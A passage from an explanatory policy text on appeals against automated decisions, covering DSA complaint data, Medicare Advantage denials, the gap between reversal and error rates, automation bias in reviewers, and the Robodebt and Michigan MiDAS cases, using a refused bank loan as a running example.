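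Police often described a facial-recognition match as only an investigative lead. They would then show a witness the matched photograph, and the witness's identification became the evidence. Reliability hearings cover only evidence for trial, so the defence usually couldn't get one about the match that had led police to the client.

Independent experts were scarce because many worked for software companies or the government. One defender could not pay experts until the end of a case. Asking the laboratory to rerun the program under different assumptions could reveal the defence's strategy to the prosecution. A participant whose office had its own experts called the difference "night and day".

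When defenders came close to a serious test of the software, the prosecution or the company sometimes withdrew the evidence, or prosecutors offered a plea deal that was too good to refuse. This helped the client, but the software's reliability went unexamined, and the next defendant's lawyer had to start again. Jin and Salehi did not interview prosecutors or companies, who might explain these withdrawals differently.

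An organisation that runs its own appeals can avoid some of these problems. It can pay for independent advisers at the start of a case and prevent the staff defending the decision from seeing what those advisers learn. If an appeal suggests a fault in the system, the organisation can keep investigating after it has settled with the person who appealed.

### Whether the decision stands in the meantime

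The DSA doesn't suspend a decision while a complaint is pending, so the Czech photograph stayed offline until March. For a post about an election next week, a delay like that is as bad as losing the complaint. But if every complaint suspended a removal, people could keep threats and scams online by complaining.

HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026) shows what can happen when a decision takes effect at once. Margaret Hvatum, who is 70 and has an immune deficiency, had relied on a medicine for more than a decade. When she changed Medicare Advantage plans at the start of 2026, her new insurer, Humana, refused to authorise it, and a four-week supply cost $8,141.94 without insurance. She missed several weekly doses, developed an infection and spent a night in a hospital that charged more than $18,000. HealthDay doesn't report that software made the decision, but the problem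 would be the same if it had, because a later reversal could not have replaced the missed doses.

If a decision takes away something a person already has, such as a treatment, a benefit or an account, the organisation should normally let them keep it until it has decided the appeal, unless that would endanger someone. This would not help the refused borrower, because suspending the refusal would not give her a loan. She needs a quick answer, and perhaps a promise that the bank will honour the interest rate it was offering when she applied.

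### How often complaints succeed under the DSA

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems by February 2026. The platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, which left about 115 million without a reversal. The outside bodies have reported only tens of thousands of eligible disputes.

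In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. Use has grown quickly since. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

Over that year the centre examined the disputed content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 of them, or 59%. In another 7,378 cases it decided for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. If it had counted those as ordinary reversals, its rate would have been 88%. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of the cases where it carried out a substantive legal review. Readers therefore need to know how each dispute body treats defaults before comparing reversal rates.

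Missing content affects disputes about account suspensions most. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind, but platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150. The centre overturned the suspension in 35% of those. The rate may be quite different for the rest, because the platforms' cooperation determined which suspensions the centre could examine.

Users also need the platform to act on the result. The final outcome for the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of its TikTok cases, but in only about 13% of its cases involving Meta's platforms.

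### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

More than half of people eligible for Medicare, the US health programme for older people and some disabled people, choose a private Medicare Advantage plan. These plans require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before many treatments. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* that insurers denied 4.1 million of those requests, or 7.7%. Only 11.5% of the denials led to an appeal, up from 7.5% in 2019. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

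These figures cover all denials and don't show how many involved an algorithm, so the 80.7% is not a reversal rate for automated denials. CSG Actuarial's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* lists what insurers must report to the federal agency that runs Medicare: the number of decisions, whether they approved the request, and the number and outcome of appeals. The list doesn't include the use of automation. According to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026), AI may support an insurer's review but can't deny a claim by itself, and a 2023 federal rule requires insurers to consider each patient's circumstances.

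It also doesn't show that most denials were wrong. Some result from incomplete paperwork, such as a missing code, and the insurer may reverse the denial once the doctor supplies what was missing. And KFF's figure covers only the small share of denials that someone appealed.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 applications in a year, 10,000 of the applicants appeal, and reviewers reverse 8,000 of the refusals. The reversal rate is 80%. By the reviewers' standard, at least 8% of all the refusals were wrong. The bank can't be certain from the appeals how many of the other 90,000 refusals were wrong. If a fifth were, that adds 18,000 errors and brings the error rate to 26%.

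In general, let $a$ be the share of refusals that people appeal, $r$ the reversal rate, and $u$ the share of unappealed refusals that the reviewers would have reversed. The error rate by the reviewers' standard is

$$e = ar + (1-a)u.$$

With the bank's numbers, $e = 0.08 + 0.9u$. The error rate could be from 8%, if every unappealed refusal was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong. It equals the reversal rate of 80% only if the people who didn't appeal had cases as good as those who did. That is unlikely, because someone who can prove a mistake has more reason to appeal. But some people with good cases will have missed the deadline or never learned that they could appeal, so $u$ is probably not zero.

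To estimate $u$, the bank has to audit refusals that nobody appealed. It should draw a random sample of them and mix the files with ordinary appeals, so that reviewers apply the same standard to both. If reviewers find that 200 of 1,000 sampled refusals were wrong, the estimate of $u$ is 20%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This puts the overall error rate between roughly 24% and 28%.

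The reviewers need more than the bank's files. If a file still lists a debt that the applicant has repaid, a reviewer who sees only that file will confirm the refusal. Someone has to ask the sampled applicants for the information they would have given in an appeal. Some won't reply, and the bank should report how many, because their cases may differ from the rest. The bank should also offer to reconsider the wrong refusals it finds.

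The same calculation for Medicare Advantage gives a minimum error rate of about 9%, counting partial reversals. The health department's inspector general examined denials directly and found that 13% met the criteria of original, government-run Medicare, WTOP News reports. That finding is older and was based on a different test, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But if both applied to 2024, roughly 4% of unappealed denials would have been wrong, affecting about 150,000 people. The insurers' 80.7% reversal rate would then be about six times the true error rate across all denials.

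### Who gets a human the first time

Some people never need the appeal channel because a human handles their case from the start. Lévesque argues in *Analog Privilege* that elites can avoid automated systems and get personal treatment, while everyone else receives a rough statistical guess. On social media, for example, governments and high-profile users escape the crude automated moderation applied to ordinary users. She also cites a parent's account of American child-welfare systems, which flag poor families who get mental-health care through public insurance. Families who pay a private therapist for the same condition don't appear in the data.

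Lévesque accepts that human treatment is flawed too and that the well-connected had back channels long before AI. She objects to some people being able to choose how an institution deals with them when others can't. An appeal channel can reduce this inequality, but it can also add to it because people with time, confidence and a lawyer are more likely to use it. Public defenders' clients are at the other extreme. Jin and Salehi cite a 2019 report that some defenders in New Orleans had about seven minutes for each client.

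At the bank, a wealthy customer's adviser might call the credit department and have an outdated debt removed before the model processes the application. An ordinary applicant gets the same attention only if she appeals a refusal. The bank can measure this difference by recording every human intervention, including informal ones, and comparing them across customers. It can also assign reviewers' time by how much the decision matters to the applicant rather than how much her business is worth. Random audits also help by giving a human review to people who would never have asked for one.

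### Signs that a channel is failing

An organisation can use data it already has or could easily collect to watch for most problems. Each sign of a problem may have a harmless explanation, so it is only a reason to investigate.

| Sign | What may be wrong | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Few appeals, most of them successful | People with good cases don't know about the channel or give up before using it. | Most refusals are right, and people can tell when they have a strong case. |
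| Many people open the form and never send it | The form is too long, asks for documents they don't have, or isn't in their language. | Some learn from the first page that they need a different office. |
| Late answers | The organisation has too few reviewers, or they can't get the files. | A sudden increase in appeals has caused a temporary backlog. |
| Many inadmissible appeals | The notice doesn't explain what the channel covers. | A news story has prompted complaints about something else. |
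| Many defaults, or settlements just before a ruling | The organisation is avoiding scrutiny of its system. | It is correcting obvious mistakes early. |
| Hardly any appeals from some groups | Those groups face barriers of language, cost or trust. | The system makes fewer mistakes about them. |

The first sign is clear in Medicare Advantage, but early settlement is harder to interpret. Platforms corrected their own decisions at the outset in 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, but the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. The platform with the higher share may be more willing to admit mistakes, or it may make more mistakes that are obvious.

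An organisation should report how long its slowest cases took as well as the average, because an average can hide late answers. Appeals Centre Europe's average of 65 days includes disputes that took two weeks and others that took three months. The organisation can also ask a sample of people who abandoned the form why they stopped. Abiri also proposes that organisations keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes, which would let outsiders look for the same signs.

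## Reviewing a challenged decision

Once the bank receives the borrower's appeal and proof of repayment, it must decide what question its reviewer will answer, what evidence the reviewer will consider, and whether the reviewer will be a person. These choices can determine the outcome. The model ran correctly in her case, so a reviewer who may only check for that will confirm the refusal.

### A fresh decision or a check for error

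A reviewer may decide afresh whether the bank should lend to her, or only check whether the bank made a mistake that justifies changing its answer. Her challenge over the repaid debt should succeed either way, since the bank made a factual mistake that affected the result. But only a fresh decision is sure to take her new job contract into account, because the bank made no error by not considering a document it never had.

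Checking for error is quicker and treats applicants more consistently. Suppose two people each have a correct estimate of 0.85 and only one appeals. A reviewer who is free to be generous may give that person a loan, while the other, with an identical case, gets none. The bank can limit this problem by letting reviewers reassess the facts but holding them to the same 0.90 cut-off.

The bank also has to decide what an applicant can challenge on appeal. Lyons and colleagues list the output, the inputs, the training data, the decision rules and the process that produced the model. A loan reviewer can deal with challenges to the output and the inputs. If an applicant argues that the training data misrepresent people like her, a reviewer who can't change the model should pass her argument to someone who can, instead of rejecting it.

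### The original file or new evidence

Reviewing only the original file is quick and shows whether the organisation decided correctly given the information it had, but it fails when the file is wrong. To address this, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) advises organisations to give the reviewer all the relevant data the system used. The reviewer should also have to consider any further evidence from the person affected.

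The reviewer should note when the borrower repaid her debt, because only repayment before she applied points to a fault in the bank's records. In that case, the refusal was wrong from the start. If she repaid the debt a week after applying, the refusal was right and her circumstances have changed, so she needs recourse. The bank may still choose to count the payment to save her a new application.

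The reviewer may also find something new against her, such as a missed payment that the model overlooked. According to Lyons and colleagues, best practice in Australian administrative law is to warn people that a decision is likely to go against them and let them respond. A bank reviewer should do the same before relying on the missed payment, because it could be another mistake in the file.

### Independence and the fear of blame

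When software refuses a loan, no individual made the original decision. The closest thing to a decision-maker is the lending team that chose the model and is responsible for its results. That team understands the system and can get the data quickly, but it has an interest in finding that the decision was right.

In Australian administrative law, a challenged decision usually goes to internal review first and then to an outside body. The same order would suit a bank. An internal reviewer can correct an outdated debt record in days, which leaves the slower outside body free for disputes where the bank stands by its decision.

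Independence also depends on what happens to reviewers who disagree with the model. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the regulator's advice that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the model. This is hard to achieve in lending. If a reviewer approves a loan and the borrower defaults, his managers will see the mistake, but if he confirms a wrong refusal, they will probably never find out. A bank that judges reviewers by default rates alone therefore gives them a reason to confirm refusals. It could correct for this by having a second person re-examine a sample of each reviewer's confirmed refusals.

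### A human, a second model or both

Many of the Australian submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied called for human review. The researchers suggest that the reasons include respect for human dignity and distrust of automated decisions. In a loan case, a human reviewer can also weigh the borrower's job contract and ask the borrower about it. But few submissions considered whether procedures designed to catch human errors and biases would also catch a model's mistakes.

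Software reviews decisions faster and more consistently than people do. Rerunning the same model on the same data will normally give the same answer, but rerunning it on corrected data is the quickest way to learn that a result of 0.86 should have been 0.93. A different model provides a more independent check, though less so if the bank trained both models on the same lending records. Lyons and colleagues expect people to make the same complaints about automated review as about the original decision, such as that it ignores their individual circumstances.

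A language model could compare the borrower's bank statement with her file, but it might trust the first system too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models that check software for security flaws rely too heavily on the assurances of a conventional scanning tool. It also tests whether remedies developed for people, such as committing to an answer before seeing the tool's, work on these models. A bank should test any model it uses this way on files that the first system is known to have got wrong.

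The law often rules out a purely automated review. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits it for complaints to online platforms, and Article 22C of the UK GDPR entitles people to human intervention in significant, solely automated decisions. In these cases, software can recalculate an estimate, but a person has to decide which facts are true and whether the challenged decision should stand.

### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

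The ICO wants reviewers to have the discretion and authority to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's outputs, limitations and risks, including bias. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the new draft puts more emphasis than earlier guidance on the capacity of the people involved in decisions. For loans, useful training would cover what an estimate of 0.86 means, which applicants the model tends to misjudge, and how often credit records are out of date.

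If the organisation needs longer than the usual month to respond, it must tell the person why before that month ends. The ICO sets no minimum time for examining a case. A reviewer who has to clear 100 appeals in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which is too little time to make good use of the authority to overturn decisions. To avoid this, a bank could time some careful reviews and hire enough staff to work at that pace.

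The ICO distinguishes human *intervention*, which a person requests after a decision, from human *involvement*, which can keep a decision from being solely automated. An organisation's spot checks don't count as human intervention, because the person affected has to be able to start the review.

Contesting a decision is a separate safeguard, and the ICO says less about it. Organisations must have a way for people to challenge or appeal decisions, and must tell them how to use it. A borrower who only wants human intervention doesn't have to give a reason for asking a person to look at her case. If she contests a loan refusal, she is claiming that it is wrong, and an adequate reply has to address her argument. A reviewer could read her whole file and still fail to do that. The ICO accepts that in practice people may ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the decision all at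 once, so a bank shouldn't make them specify which of these they are doing.

This guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO has scheduled the final version for winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice will follow, and courts will have to take it into account. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

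### Why reviewers defer to the system

Even a trained reviewer with full authority may follow the model too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Researchers call the resulting error an error of commission if the reviewer follows wrong advice. For example, he might confirm the refusal because the model gave 0.86, even though the bank statement in front of him shows that the borrower repaid. He makes an error of omission if he never checks the age of the debt because the system didn't flag it.

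In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. At many organisations, confirming a decision takes one click, while overturning it takes a written justification and perhaps a manager's signature. A bank can remove this difference by requiring written reasons for both.

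In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but the researchers also found a 7% rate of automation bias, in which experts abandoned a correct initial estimate for wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, describes the evidence on whether time pressure makes reviewers defer more as inconclusive and notes that the effect may depend on the task.

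Other studies have found less deference. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. When studies did find bias among such experts, the evidence was much weaker than in studies of other participants, many of whom were paid online workers with no stake in the result. Trained loan reviewers may therefore defer less than most laboratory results suggest.

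Reviewers' deference to a tool can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson (2018), who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier practice. A test of reviewers in their first month may not show how they work a year later.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, reports that most employers thought their staff made the decisions and used automated scores only for support. But the regulator often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. In its case study, a manager is trained to review every candidate but concentrates on those marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

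This problem may not show up in organisations' own reports. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. The employers in the recruitment study would probably have said the same. But the managers in that study were making first decisions, and a reviewer with a named person's complaint and a bank statement has more reason to look closely.

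### Measuring deference

The simplest way to measure automation bias is to count how often reviewers agree with the system. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) does this in an experiment on parole decisions. But if 95 of 100 appealed refusals are correct, a perfect reviewer will agree with 95, while one who upholds every refusal without opening the file will agree with all 100. Guidance from ADGM, the international financial centre in Abu Dhabi, recommends recording why reviewers accept or reject outputs as well as how often, and flagging routine agreement. The recorded reasons help only if they are specific to the case.

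A better test needs files with known right answers and a record of the reviewer's judgement before and after he sees the model's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares US military cadets with the general public, follows this order. Participants classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then see a correct or incorrect recommendation attributed to an AI system or a human analyst.

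A bank could do the same with old applications. Let $N$ be the number of test files in which the reviewer's first judgement is right and the model is wrong, and let $k$ be the number in which he then switches to the model's answer. His rate of harmful deference is

$$b = \frac{k}{N}.$$

If he switches in 6 of 50 such files, $b$ is 12%. The bank should also count the files in which he corrected a mistake after seeing a correct output. If there were 20 of those, showing him the output prevented more errors than it caused, though six applicants would still have been wrongly refused or wrongly granted loans.

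*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that asking reviewers to decide before they see the output also reduces their reliance on it. Explanations are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the whole task unaided. A reviewer can easily check "Refused because of an unpaid debt of $4,000" against a bank statement, but a list of 40 numerical weights may only make the refusal look more scientific.

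### How people judge review procedures

Several experiments have tested what kinds of review seem fair to the people affected. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared different forms of appeal against social-media moderation with no appeal at all. None of the forms made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made participants feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the particular decision but also raised broader complaints that a review of one post can't settle, about automation, inconsistent treatment and the goals of moderation.

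In *What's the Appeal? Perceptions of Review Processes for Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Lyons and colleagues had participants repeatedly choose between review procedures that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. The researchers inferred from these choices how much each feature mattered. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In a survey, they also rated human review with participation as the fairest, partly because they thought it offered the best chance of a favourable outcome.

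In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a loan-approval scenario and varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations led participants to see the process as more informative, and the chance to contest made the procedure itself seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

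Appeals made no difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment, but a right to contest did in the loan scenario. This may be because participants already had opinions about Facebook, whereas the lender was fictional. Having a human involved also mattered in the 2022 study but not in the 2023 one. People may value a human reviewer when they compare procedures side by side, but give little weight to human oversight when it is one feature of a single procedure.

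The closest study to a recent replication supports the idea that it matters who the human is. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) examined how people affected by decisions judge different combinations of humans and algorithms. They varied the decision-maker's profile and other characteristics of the process in an experiment with 223 participants. Only the profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest participants thought the decision-maker was. It influenced perceived fairness through perceived ability and integrity. A bank might therefore gain more trust by telling the borrower about the reviewer's qualifications and authority than by simply promising human review.

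Perceived fairness can help a bank predict whether people will use a procedure and feel heard, but it can't show whether reviewers reach correct decisions. The borrower in a fictional loan scenario never repays or defaults, so researchers can't check the decision against an outcome. People's views of fairness also depend heavily on whether they win. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of five explanation styles in which the result affected perceived fairness more than the style did.

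A procedure can seem fairer without helping anyone find mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) studied people who made decisions with AI recommendations. Explanations changed how fair these people thought the system was, and that perception was related to how readily they followed its recommendations. But the explanations didn't help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A bank that surveys its applicants should therefore also test its reviewers on files with known errors.

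### Two reviews of the refused loan

In a poor review, the borrower's appeal goes to the lending team. An employee opens a screen that shows the estimate of 0.86 and the words "outstanding debt". He doesn't open the attachment containing the bank statement she sent. He reruns the model on the same data, gets 0.86 again and confirms the refusal. The lender then sends her a polite letter to say that a member of staff has carefully reviewed her application.

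In a good review, the appeal goes to someone who doesn't work for the lending team. He sees her application, the credit file, the bank statement and her job contract, but not yet the model's estimate. He concludes that she repaid the debt before applying and writes this down. The company she had owed confirms the date. A colleague then runs the model without the debt and gets 0.93, which is above the cut-off, so the reviewer overturns the refusal. He no longer needs the contract to decide the case, but he mentions it in his reply so that she knows he read it.

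In Australia, a statement of reasons for a government decision must give the findings on important facts, the evidence for those findings and the reasons for the decision. The record of a good review contains the same three things.

| Entry | Record of the poor review | Record of the good review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | "Lending team" | Name, relevant training, authority to approve the loan |
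| Applicant's argument | "Unhappy with decision" | The bank counted a debt that she had already repaid |
| Evidence considered | Model estimate | Application, credit file, bank statement, job contract |
| Judgement before seeing the estimate | None | She repaid the debt three weeks before applying |
| Checks | Model run again on the same data: 0.86 | Date confirmed by the former creditor; model run without the debt: 0.93 |
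| Outcome | Refusal upheld | Refusal overturned; it was wrong when the bank made it |
| Reasons | "Does not meet lending criteria" | Her corrected estimate is above the 0.90 cut-off |
| Time spent | 3 minutes | 45 minutes |

The good review could still have ended in a refusal. If the corrected estimate had been 0.88, the reviewer would have had to judge whether the job contract raised the borrower's chances above 0.90, and he might reasonably have decided that it didn't. She could then take the record to an outside body and dispute that judgement. With the poor review's record, she would first have to prove that the bank had ignored her bank statement.

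## Correcting the decision and the system behind it

Once the reviewer overturns the refusal, the borrower gets her loan, but the bank may owe her more than that. While she waited, she may have borrowed $10,000 elsewhere at 14% instead of 9%, which adds about $250 in interest over six months. The credit agency may still list her repaid debt as unpaid, so the next lender will see the same error. If the agency was slow to record repayments to one creditor, other people have probably been refused loans for the same reason.

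A full correction can involve four remedies: reversing the decision, compensating the person for its effects, correcting the data wherever they were sent, and finding other people harmed by the same fault. An appeal can achieve only the first of these, because the reviewer usually sees only one file and can change only one decision.

Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects a record must tell everyone it disclosed the record to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But the bank received the wrong record from the agency, so Article 19 doesn't require it to tell the agency about the correction. The borrower has to ask the agency for a correction, and once the agency makes it, the agency must notify the lenders it supplied. The bank could help by forwarding her proof to the agency with her permission.

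### How Robodebt turned uneven pay into debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the scheme divided the income in their tax records evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what they had reported.

Take a simplified benefit that pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300. A woman works for the first 10 fortnights of the tax year, earns $1,560 in each, and claims nothing. She then starts a course, earns nothing and correctly receives the full $600 for the other 16 fortnights. Her income for the year is $15,600, or an average of $600 over 26 fortnights. The computer assumes that she earned $600 in each fortnight for which she truthfully reported zero. It calculates an overpayment, in dollars,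 of

$$16 \times 0.5 \times (600 - 300) = 2{,}400.$$

She owes nothing, but the scheme could bill her $2,640, including a 10% "recovery fee". Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide (The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*).

Averaging would have given the right answer if she had earned $600 every fortnight. Justice Murphy's declaration in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) reflects this by covering debts for which the government relied solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income.

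Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious discrepancies by hand and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. The scheme dropped these checks. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### What happened to 431 tribunal decisions

People could challenge these debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the use of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. Many of these challenges worked for the people who brought them. But there was only about one such decision for every thousand people with an unlawful debt, and the tribunal didn't publish first-tier decisions.

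In March 2017 tribunal member Terry Carney held that averaging was unlawful. The welfare department's written submissions had not answered two of the legal questions he asked it to address. The department concluded that it had no grounds to appeal, but it kept averaging and did not mention the decision to the tribunal in later cases. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she never read a 2017 tribunal finding against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). In May 2018 someone in the department advised against appealing another decision because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

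The department justified continuing by pointing out that not every tribunal member rejected averaging. This disagreement was a good reason to seek a binding court ruling, but the department never sought one.

Court cases ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and Katherine Prygodicz and others began a class action. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful later that month, in a case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for one woman, Deanna Amato. Her individual challenge helped to stop Robodebt and, unlike the earlier ones, took place in open court with publicly funded lawyers.

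### Two settlements for the same people

Murphy approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021. He saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. A royal commission, an official inquiry with the power to demand evidence, then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to appeal against the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

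The government settled again before a court could test that claim. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, on 23 June 2026, Justice Beach approved up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sum. This includes A$475 million for compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that funded part of the litigation. The rest covers legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration.

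People who repaid more than they actually owed can claim a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who repaid nothing, or no more than they owed, can claim A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them harm. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Close relatives can claim for an illness caused by a death that a Robodebt contributed to. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028.

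The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered. That is fewer than three in ten of the people with unlawful debts, even if every registration was valid. Anyone who missed the final deadline in May 2026 gets no share but keeps any earlier refunds and payments. Requiring registration makes sense for a claim about illness, which only the claimant can describe. It is harder to justify for the A$1,750, because the government already knew who had repaid what. The 2021 scheme paid eligible people using bank details that the government held.

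### Automatic findings of fraud in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had a related problem with MiDAS, a US$52 million computer system that compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. If the two didn't match, MiDAS sent the claimant questions and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. But fraud depends on what a person knew and intended, and a discrepancy may come from an employer's mistake or a misunderstood form. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the system's conclusions before large penalties were imposed (Bridge Michigan, *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, 2024).

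The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people had received automatic fraud findings between 2013 and 2015. They could appeal, but many missed the deadline because the agency had sent notices to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. In 2015, after claimants sued in federal court, the agency stopped making the findings without human involvement. It later reviewed 22,427 of the findings and reversed about 93%. The review reached people who had never managed to file an appeal.

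Compensation reached far fewer people. In January 2024 Michigan's Court of Claims gave final approval to a US$20 million settlement in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action begun in 2015. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000 and says they will get back more than the agency took. That is fewer than one in ten of the people affected, based on the agency's first estimate. The state supreme court had narrowed the group in 2019 by ruling on how soon people had to give notice of a claim. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the judge praised the lawyers for a settlement of "100 percent" or better for those they could represent.

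A later case, *Saunders*, concerned a different fault at the same agency, which had ordered workers to repay benefits before it could determine whether they had appealed in time. *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2024) describes a US$55 million fund for these workers. The court gave the settlement final approval in May 2025, according to *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (Ferguson, 2025). Correcting MiDAS's fraud findings evidently didn't fix the agency's appeals process.

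### The case against relying on individual challenges

Critics of individual rights to contest argue that these rights burden the people least able to use them and leave the faulty system running. Both cases support this. Murphy observed that many people on benefits are "ill-equipped" to understand or challenge an alleged debt. In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau and colleagues add that many can't afford a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and an appeal takes time away from work or caring for relatives.

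An organisation can also profit from a fault by correcting it only for people who appeal. If it wrongly demands $1,000 from each of 10,000 people, all of them pay, and 500 appeal and win, it refunds $500,000 and keeps $9.5 million. Unless somebody looks for the other 9,500 people, granting every appeal costs the organisation less than refunding everyone.

Settlements can hide a fault in the same way. In *Learning from merits review* (2024), the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four Australian agencies respond to tribunal cases. About three-quarters of the cases against the agency that runs disability support settled before a hearing, which led some people to believe that the agency would fund certain kinds of support only if they appealed. None of the four agencies emphasised analysing why its cases settled.

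One reply is that appeals can reveal patterns if someone collects the evidence. The 431 decisions contained what the government needed to know, but most of them stayed in a filing system. Australia has since replaced the tribunal with one that must publish decisions involving significant conclusions of law. The new tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can rule on questions that affect many cases, and most other tribunal members must take its rulings into account.

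Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal when he described these reforms, thinks they would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. He accepts that the department might have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle. A more recent dispute also gives reason for caution. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department was recalculating certain other debts. That October, the Ombudsman notes, the department announced it would proceed on its own interpretation of the law. This disagreement was at least public, so outsiders could contest it.

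### Giving groups a right to contest

The other reply is to stop relying on individuals. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri trace a shift in American and EU law towards involving affected groups, often marginalised ones, in how organisations govern AI and data. They argue that lawmakers should treat these groups as rights holders, and they propose several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. They also want groups to be able to exercise existing individual rights collectively.

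With such a right, an Australian welfare organisation might have challenged averaging itself in 2016. It would not have had to find a recipient with the stamina to sue, or worry that the department would cancel that person's debt to end the case. The class actions in both countries came after the harm and paid only people who met their deadlines and fit their definitions. A group could use its right earlier, perhaps before the system went live, if the public knew about the system. Partly for this reason, *Challenging the Machine* recommends that governments give public notice before they adopt an automated system.

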